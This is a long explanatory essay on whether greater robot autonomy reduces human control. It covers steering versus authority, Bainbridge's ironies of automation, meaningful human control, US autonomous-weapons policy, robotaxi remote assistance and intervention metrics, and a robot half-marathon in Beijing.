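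Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, was more optimistic. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others. Sheridan was more doubtful, despite having helped create both the ten levels and the four stages. According to EE World, he thought that a science of dividing work between people and machines might be unachievable, and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

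## Whether more robot autonomy means less human control

On the zero-sum view, a robot and its operator share a fixed amount of control, so the operator loses whatever control the robot gains. Under this assumption, Kim and colleagues explain, if the person's involvement is 90%, the robot's must be 10%. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation encourage this view because the computer's part in the decision grows until, at level 10, the person has none.

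More autonomy generally means less human control over a robot's steering, as in a driverless taxi, where the passenger doesn't turn the wheel. But people also control robots by deciding where they may go, forbidding particular actions and switching them off, and people can keep these powers as a robot takes on more work. It is harder to say whether these powers are useful when the robot works quickly and the person has stopped paying attention.

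### Two scales instead of one

Kim and colleagues replace the single scale with two, one for the operator's involvement while the robot runs and one for the robot's own goal-directed involvement. A teleoperated robot has high human involvement and low robot involvement. A robot that wanders without a purpose is low on both, while a drone swarm is typically high on both. The wandering robot and the swarm show that the two amounts don't always add up to 100%.

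The swarm is a weaker example against the zero-sum view than it looks. An operator who spends an hour directing 60 drones one at a time is busy throughout, but each drone gets an average of only one minute's attention. Human involvement is high for the swarm as a whole but low for any single drone, which is roughly what the zero-sum view predicts. The example is stronger if the operator mostly gives orders to the whole group at once.

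Part of the zero-sum view is also true by definition, because more operational autonomy means less involvement by the operator. But involvement isn't the same as control, since a person can be busy pressing buttons that make little difference, or can have the final say without doing anything.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, plots automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets the exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames and previews the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person's face to refocus.

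Shneiderman also describes four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief:

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes |
| **Much automation** | A machine chooses the doses using body sensors and the time of day | The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps |

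The design with high autonomy and high human control works because the patient can feel the pain, which the sensors can't measure, and the software can calculate a dose from data about the patient and the disease. Adding the calculation doesn't make the patient's request less important.

Even this pump sometimes overrides the patient, since it limits the total dose. Shneiderman accepts such limits because too much human control can also kill people. For example, jet designers deliberately limit the pilot's control for safety by making the reverse thrusters work only when a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

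Shneiderman's chart has no units, and the paper leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research, so some placements are debatable. The paper presents lifts as an example of high automation with high human control, but a passenger chooses a floor and decides little else, so someone who counted decisions would rate human control much lower. Shneiderman also accepts that some machines, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to act too quickly for any human control. The chart therefore shows that a trade-off between autonomy and control isn't inevitable, but not how often one occurs.

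### Steering and authority

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "control" to mean both steering and authority. Steering means determining a robot's movements as they happen. Authority means having the power to set limits on what a robot does, veto its actions and stop it, and being answerable for the results.

A farmer who owns a robot tractor can have a great deal of authority over it without ever steering it. Suppose the farmer marks the edges of the field on a map and forbids work on wet ground. The tractor asks for permission before it crosses a stream, which the farmer can refuse, and the farmer can stop it at any time by phone. If the tractor flattens a neighbour's fence, the neighbour will complain to the farmer.

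Steering and authority can also change separately. If a software update lets the tractor drive round fallen branches, the farmer no longer has to come out and steer past them, but can still limit or stop the tractor in all the same ways. The farmer would lose some authority if another update removed the stop button from the phone, even though the tractor would drive no better than before.

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz similarly distinguish definitions of autonomy that concern what a robot can do from those that concern its relationship with people. They put Sheridan's levels in the second group because the levels take the machine's capability for granted and specify who is responsible for starting, ending or intervening in its behaviour. A robot could therefore move down Sheridan's scale without becoming less capable if its owner told it to ask before acting.

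Companies already distinguish between what employees are able to do and what they may do without a manager's approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. Their scheme, developed at ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do and separately sets a level for what it may do. As the permitted level rises, people stop supervising each step and set goals and limits beforehand. At the highest level, they only write policies.

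On this account, people keep their authority as robots are permitted to do more, but they exercise it earlier. They still lose one kind of control, because someone writing a rule on Monday can't take account of what happens on Thursday. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that human control becomes less direct and mistakes harder to reverse.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a public policy article, uses the word "control" even more broadly. It distinguishes direct control, such as being able to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which it describes as the level of trust someone can have in the machine's performance. Trust may be a good reason for wanting less control, but it is clearer not to call it control, because trusting a taxi completely doesn't enable a passenger to change its route.

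### Authority that nobody can use

An operator can have every power on the list but be unable to use any of them in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before operators react, "rendering their authority meaningless". Robots act more slowly than trading algorithms, but the same problem can arise.

If the robot tractor is 20 metres from a ditch and heading for it at 2 metres per second when it warns the farmer, the farmer has 10 seconds to stop it. Reading and understanding the warning takes 6 seconds, pressing the button takes 2, and the tractor needs 1 more to stop, so it stops just short of the ditch. At 3 metres per second, the farmer would have less than 7 seconds and the tractor would go in. The farmer's authority and the tractor's ability to make decisions are the same in both cases.

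The number of robots matters as well as their speed. If 40 warehouse robots each send one operator two approval requests a minute, the operator has three quarters of a second for each request. The company could truthfully say that a person approved everything the robots did, even though the operator had no time to consider the requests.

People also need to understand what they are approving. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports criticism of the common requirement that a military operator be part of the process that leads to an attack. Critics find this too loose because the operator may have little information and time, and the way the system presents that information may bias the decision.

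The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were in command of the aircraft but didn't know enough to use that authority. According to Shneiderman, the designers of an automatic flight control system believed that it couldn't fail. The manual didn't mention the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it.

These cases are a serious objection to the view that authority is enough for control, but they don't fully restore the zero-sum view, because sometimes the remedy is more automation. If the tractor could recognise ditches from 60 metres away, or slow down whenever its estimate of the ground was uncertain, the farmer would have more time to decide.

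### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives a deeper reason to doubt that people can keep control of automated machines. Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to automate as much of their work as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, which are likely to include the hardest ones. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

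Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch something that hardly ever changes. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. And while someone who has been controlling a process by hand already knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next, someone responding to an alarm has to work this out first, often when there is least time to do it.

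For example, a remote pilot might take over from a laundry robot only when it gets stuck. If the robot learns to fold towels and shirts, the pilot will handle only harder items, such as fitted sheets and tangled straps, and will get less practice at folding than when the robot couldn't fold anything. As the robot improves, the pilot's cases become rarer and more unusual.

Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants could hide this problem because their operators had learned to run the process by hand. Later operators might never get the chance. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

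The argument applies much less to robots that can safely stop when something goes wrong. A laundry robot that gets stuck can wait while its pilot works out what to do, so if the pilot's skills have faded, the main result is a longer delay. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a pilot's faded skills can lead to deaths.

### Experiments on routine work and failures

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in a 2014 review that pooled 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much of the work the machine did, then compared how people performed when it worked and when it failed. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they performed worse after a failure and were less aware of the situation.

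The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. The pipe-repair robot that leaves the engineer to decide which cracks to repair would be on the safer side of this boundary. If the robot also made that decision, the engineer would no longer have to think through each case.

These results fit Bainbridge's argument but don't test all of it, because laboratory experiments are usually too short to show skills fading over years. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection that nearly all the participants were students applies here too. Students who learned a task that morning had little skill to lose, so the experiments may underestimate the problem. But experienced operators might also recover from failures much better than students.

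### How much control people feel they have

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied people's feeling of control over household robots. They showed 21 people a video of a wheeled robot with an arm and described four versions of it: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one that a professional operated remotely, and one that the user operated remotely. Participants imagined using each version and answered six questions, on a five-point scale, about things such as control, predictability and responsibility.

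Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the answers. The predicted rating was 3.37 for a robot that the user controlled directly. It fell by 0.87 if the robot acted autonomously and by 2.00 if a third party, meaning the manufacturer or a remote operator, programmed or operated it. If both were true, the total drop was 0.98 less than the sum of the two. The rating rose by 1.25 if the participant expressed trust in the third party.

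| Robot | Acts by itself | Who programs or operates it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | No | User | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | Yes | User | 2.5 |
| Remotely operated, with trust | No | Professional operator | 2.6 |
| Remotely operated, without trust | No | Professional operator | 1.4 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the zero-sum view. Replacing a remote operator with autonomous software makes the robot much more autonomous but hardly changes the user's predicted sense of control, because the user wasn't steering in either case. The software takes control from the operator, so any claim that a robot's autonomy reduces human control has to specify whose control it reduces.

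Autonomy did reduce the rating, from 3.4 to 2.5, when the user was the one giving up control. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the user-programmed robot still did much better than the fully autonomous one. They attribute this to the user's control over the programming, but the descriptions differed in other ways. Participants read that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied, and that the fully autonomous robot might start some jobs without a command. The study can't show how much of the difference came from programming the robot and how much from being able to take it over.

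Participants wanted more control over some jobs than others. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they most often preferred the fully autonomous or user-programmed robot. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the user-controlled robot first, with one participant writing "I only trust myself here", and the fully autonomous robot came last.

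The sample was small, with 18 women and 3 men aged 18 to 34, all recruited at an American university. None of them used the robots for the study. A feeling of control can also be mistaken. Several participants worried they would operate the robot badly, so the version that gave them the strongest sense of control might have produced the worst snack.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that matters for moral responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted more than a person pressing a button when a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

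Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes partly from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. They discuss someone with a severe fear of open spaces who knows they should go out to help a person in the street, but can't. Their failure to go out comes from their own mind, but it doesn't respond to the reasons they accept.

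A system can behave correctly for a while without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Checking whether a system meets the tracking condition requires asking what it would do if the relevant facts were different, for example if the animal in the snow were a husky.

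Tracing requires a link between what the system does and at least one human involved in its design or use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this person must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility. They may have made the relevant decision long before the system acts. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

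#### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines between hospital wards with nobody steering or watching it. The hospital wants prompt deliveries, but it also wants the robot to move aside for emergency teams. The robot has always done so. Then a team comes running without its usual trolley, and the robot stays in the middle of the corridor.

The robot was responding to trolleys rather than emergencies, much as the software responded to snow. It therefore failed the tracking condition even on days when it moved aside. Engineers could have discovered this by testing it with a team that had no trolley and with a trolley parked by a wall.

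A robot can also follow one person's reasons perfectly and neglect another's. If a pharmacist tells it to hurry, it might take the fastest route through a ward full of sleeping patients. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes this as tracking immediate reasons but failing to track more distant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons should prevail, so the hospital would have to decide.

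Tracing requires that someone understood the robot well enough to answer for the blocked corridor. If a hospital manager had read the test results and accepted the risk, responsibility leads back to the manager. If the manufacturer had hidden the results, it leads to people at the manufacturer instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about pilots, who have a duty to check their aircraft's systems but must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what they know. If nobody understood how the robot would behave in an emergency, the condition fails, even if a nurse had signed for the medicine.

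Once the hospital had corrected these faults, the robot could meet both conditions while working alone. A teleoperated version might fail them if its operator couldn't see the corridor properly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* bases control mainly on whether a system's behaviour fits people's reasons and goals, and less on whether those people cause its movements.

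Someone could object that the hospital doesn't really control a robot that nobody can switch off, even if it responds perfectly to the hospital's reasons. A defender could answer that a robot that tracked the hospital's reasons would stop if the hospital had a good reason to stop it. But this assumes the robot is working properly, and people need a stop button most when it isn't. Tracking and tracing are useful, but people still need the power to stop the robot.

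### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

US military policy also separates autonomy from the absence of human control. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

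The definition is based on who selects the target. A drone that flies itself for hours and then hits the radar station its operator chose is semi-autonomous, no matter how little help it needed on the way.

Both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For an autonomous weapon, people must exercise much of that judgment before activation, when they decide where, when and against what to use it. The directive also requires testing to give confidence that the weapon will stay within a time and area that fit the commanders' and operators' intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or obtain more input from an operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's state and include clear procedures for deactivating its functions.

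Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exception covers weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles. The operator has very little time during such attacks, so in practice supervision may mean little more than being able to stop the weapon after it has started firing.

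"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A decision can also go out of date, as in Just Security's example of an operator who sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatter during the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for each tank separately under the original decision.

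Policy can also keep a capable weapon under closer control. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out an entire mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the drones' permission was lower than their capability.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable. Its definition of controllable concerns authority more than steering, since people must be able to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action" when necessary.

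Congress may write the human-judgment requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition of a weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would address a weakness in the current distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An operator who approves targets from a list that software drew up may count as having selected them, even without time to check the list. The weapon could then be classified as semi-autonomous even though the software did most of the selecting.

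### When autonomy and control trade off

A robot's autonomy reduces human control when both concern the same part of the job, but can increase it when they concern different parts. For example, a drone's flight controller gives the pilot much better control of where the drone goes. Shneiderman similarly points out that surgical robots let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

A person has less authority over a robot when its actions leave them too little time to notice a problem, understand it and respond. Greater autonomy often has this effect because companies use it to make robots faster or to assign more robots to each operator. A company could instead use the added autonomy to give operators fewer interruptions and earlier warnings. Whether human control decreases therefore depends partly on how the company uses the time that autonomy saves.

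The trade-off is also greater when nobody can undo a mistake. Zheng and colleagues contrast a program that saves changes to computer code, which people can reverse, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. The owner of a household robot can still move a letter that the robot put on the wrong shelf, but has no control over what happens to a letter it has shredded. An owner could reasonably let the robot shelve things on its own but require it to ask before destroying anything.

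Over time, autonomy can weaken human control by leaving people out of practice. This matters most for robots that can't stop safely and for jobs where a person has to take over at once. Regular practice can reduce the loss, but it uses up some of the labour that the robot was supposed to save.

Control can also fall for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. If the maker of a robot vacuum removed the setting that lets owners mark rooms as off-limits, owners would have less control over the vacuum, even though it would be no more autonomous than before.

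## Counting human help and measuring autonomy

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, may drive by itself for hours and then request a remote worker's help with a blocked road. If it couldn't have continued without that help, it didn't complete the trip autonomously, even though it did all the driving itself. A fleet's autonomy depends on how often its cars need such help and how much of people's time it takes. Companies mostly keep those figures secret.

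### Remote driving and remote assistance

Remote driving is teleoperation of a vehicle, while remote assistance leaves the vehicle's software in control.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. They cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the lorry is designed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey. Its remote staff's tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggested path.

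Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Tesla says in its letter that staff can take over only when a car is stationary or barely moving, and that its software then limits them to 10 miles per hour. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

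*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) identifies five federal crash reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 described remote driving at the time of a crash. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five cases, and in two it didn't mark a remote operator in the relevant field. A count of interventions based on that field alone would have missed those two.

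Advice can also have serious effects. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, who never steered it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith proposes judging a car's level of automation by what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a suitable stop, Smith would place it at SAE's level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably more accurate. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on how often the car asks for help. A car that asked only once a year could still fall short of level 4 if it blocked a junction while it waited.

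### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the figures a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would not be very informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. That objection to counting requests is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey asked for, the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed the car's plan.

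The companies were more open about what remote staff can do and how long signals take to travel:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 miles per hour | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused hard-shoulder tool | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
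| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

These delays don't include the time a worker takes to look at the scene and respond. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 10 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay matters a lot for steering but very little for deciding whether a road is closed.

Waymo wouldn't give Markey its ratio of staff to vehicles, but it has published enough for a rough estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 4 million miles of driving a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty, although some vehicles are always parked or charging.

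A better estimate uses the mileage. Seventy people on duty round the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, which is only a guess, each hour of staff time supports about 23 hours of driving. The cars may need much less help than this, because assistants spend some of their time waiting for requests. But the estimate leaves out the people who fetch stuck cars.

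#### When many cars ask at once

An average ratio can also hide what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before going.

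In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. It has since enabled its cars to detect when they are in a blackout area, so that they send fewer requests.

The same software had seemed highly autonomous that morning, before hundreds of cars needed human help with similar uncertainties at once and only a limited number of people were available to respond. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

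Tesla (2026) told the commission that its own cars in San Francisco had completed all their rides that day. But each car had a driver, so none had to wait for a shared helper.

#### Tesla's on-board monitors

Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025 with an employee, or safety monitor, supervising from the front seat of each car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) dates the first rides without a monitor to 22 January 2026. Most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis still carried monitors after the company wrote to Markey in March, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August.

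On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 1 million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, explains that "unsupervised" means without a monitor in the car. Remote staff were still available, and Tesla hasn't published how often they helped.

Tesla's California service uses a level 2 system with a human driver. Because it isn't legally an autonomous vehicle service, Tesla doesn't have to give the commission the stoppage data that Waymo and Zoox must provide, as a state official confirmed in EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Waymo wanted the commission to stop companies from calling such services "robotaxis". Tesla opposed this, arguing that existing laws against misleading advertising were enough.

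### Humanoids with remote operators

Makers of home humanoids also rely on remote staff, and their staff often control the robot's movements. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. If NEO can't yet do a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before its launch, an employee controlled it during every chore she saw. 1X was open about this and, like Tau, plans to use such sessions to train the robot to work alone.

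Other demonstrations have been less clear about human help. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then posted that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event. People were helping to control them remotely, but Tesla didn't announce this in its presentation.

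A teleoperated demonstration shows that a robot's hands are capable of folding a shirt, which many robots' hands are not. It doesn't show that the software can control the hands on its own, though viewers will often assume that it can. Labelling the video as teleoperated would avoid this misunderstanding with almost no effort. Even an accurate "autonomous" label leaves out how many attempts failed and whether someone put the shirt back between them.

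A more detailed label could name the parts of the job that a person controlled. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) divide fetching an object into going to the right place, taking the object, returning and handing it over. They call a robot remote-controlled if it can neither move around nor grasp by itself, autonomous if it can do both, and mixed if it can do only one.

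Yamamoto and colleagues tested all three arrangements on the same household robot. In the mixed version, the robot asked its operator for help in a text chat that the user could read, so it was clear who was in control. People felt the most affinity for the autonomous version and the least for the remote-controlled one. If customers react the same way, companies have a commercial reason to keep operators out of their videos.

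### Rates, neglect time and attention demand

The simplest measure of human help is the intervention rate, the number of interventions per hour, kilometre or completed task. The mean time between interventions is the reciprocal of the hourly rate. Neither measure accounts for how long each intervention lasts.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) measures how much of an operator's time a robot needs. A robot's neglect time is how long, on average, the operator can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. These two times determine the robot's attention demand, which is the share of the operator's time it uses. The inverse of attention demand estimates how many such robots one person can run.

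For a robot that needs 1 minute of help after every 9 minutes alone, the results are:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Interventions ÷ hours of operation | 6 an hour |
| Mean time between interventions | Hours of operation ÷ interventions | 10 minutes |
| Attention demand | IT ÷ (IT + NT) | 0.1 |
| Robots per operator | (IT + NT) ÷ IT | 10 |

Robots with the same attention demand can be very different to work with. One might need 6 seconds of help after every 54 seconds alone, and another might need half an hour after every four and a half hours. Both have an attention demand of 0.1. But an operator who switches between robots also needs time to work out what each one was doing. If that takes an extra minute per intervention, the estimates change a great deal:

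| Help needed | Robots per operator | With an extra minute to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds after every 54 seconds | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1 minute after every 9 minutes | 10 | 5.5 |
| 30 minutes after every 4.5 hours | 10 | 9.7 |

The estimate also assumes that no two robots need help at once. Suppose one operator has ten of the robots that need a minute's help after nine minutes alone, but both times vary randomly around those averages. In a standard queueing model, a robot that stops waits an average of about 2 minutes before help begins. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a company that can't tolerate delays needs to stay well below it. Even this model assumes that robots run into problems independently, which they did not in the San Francisco blackout.

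If a robot hasn't needed any help yet, its mean time between interventions can't be calculated. After 300 hours without an intervention, we can be 95% confident only that its intervention rate is below about one per 100 hours, assuming that conditions stay the same. A short demonstration without interventions is therefore weak evidence that a robot rarely needs help.

### How to improve the numbers without improving the robot

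A company can lower its intervention rate without improving its robots by choosing easier work. Suppose a delivery robot needs help every 10 kilometres in an old town centre and every 100 kilometres in the suburbs. If it travels 100 kilometres in each, it needs help 11 times, or about once every 18 kilometres. If it instead travels 20 kilometres in the centre and 180 in the suburbs, it needs help only about once every 53 kilometres.

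Routes can also change for good reasons. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned the company's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, and that Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide. Its rates of requests for help before and after that month would be hard to compare. The rate might even rise, because a car on local streets meets more junctions and parked lorries per mile.

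The measured rate of help also depends on the unit. A robot that moves at half its usual speed may need help half as often per hour but just as often per kilometre. Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so a company could double a cleaning robot's neglect time by accepting dirtier floors.

#### California's disengagement reports

Companies can also use a narrower definition of intervention. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which were occasions when the automated system stopped driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. When a driver took over out of caution, the company had to judge whether safety had required it. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could therefore report different totals.

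The 2019 results show how misleading a ranking could be. The Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219 miles. Baidu ranked higher, but with so few disengagements, chance could have reversed the order, since three more would have lowered its figure to about 12,000 miles. The reports also didn't adjust for road difficulty.

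Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for commercial service. A company trying to improve its disengagement figure might encourage test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Disengagement reports were still useful for noticing large changes at one company, provided its routes and its definition of a disengagement stayed the same.

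#### Stoppages

California's utilities commission uses a different measure for robotaxis carrying passengers. It counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. During the worst 11 hours of the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 such events. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

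Waymo objects that the total includes ordinary waits in traffic, and that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that a remote assistant's help was necessary. This is fair, because a car might have moved off a second later anyway. But the measure can also miss necessary help, because a stop doesn't count if a remote assistant frees the car after 119 seconds. Waymo could therefore reduce its stoppages by hiring more assistants, which would be good for other road users but wouldn't make the cars more autonomous.

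Researchers could measure how much robots depend on help by withholding it at random when it is safe to do so and recording how often the robots finish anyway. This would be easy with a robot vacuum and possible with a robotaxi on a test track. For public roads, companies could at least publish how often answers from staff changed a car's plan, how much staff time was involved, and how long the longest waits were, with separate figures for each type of road.

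### The Beijing half-marathon

The organisers of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing had to quantify autonomy to decide the winner. More than 100 teams entered robots in the 21.0975-kilometre race on 19 April 2026. About 40% of the robots navigated by themselves, and people steered the others remotely. Officials ranked all the robots together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026).

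The fastest robot was a remote-controlled machine from Honor, a smartphone maker, which finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. CGTN (2026) gives 50 minutes and 26 seconds for the winner, an autonomous robot also from Honor. The calculation was:

| Robot | Actual time | Factor | Adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | 48:19 | 1.2 | 57:59 |
| Autonomous | 50:26 | 1.0 | 50:26 |

The remote-controlled robot finished the course 2 minutes and 7 seconds faster but lost by more than seven and a half minutes in scored time. It would have had to finish the course in about 42 minutes to win.

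Any factor above about 1.044 would have given the same winner as 1.2, but a smaller factor than 1.2 could have changed the other medals. Autonomous Honor robots also took second and third place, in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). With a factor of 1.07, the remote-controlled robot's adjusted time would have been just under 52 minutes, probably enough for third place.

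#### What the factor measures

The organisers chose the factor as an incentive, not as an estimate of how much harder autonomous running is. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that adjusting the times was meant "to encourage more robots to compete autonomously". A factor of 1.5 might have encouraged even more teams to run without an operator, but it would not have made navigation any harder.

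The two Honor times suggest that autonomous navigation reduced speed by about 4%, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one run by each of two robots, which may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to run the same robot over the course several times under each kind of control.

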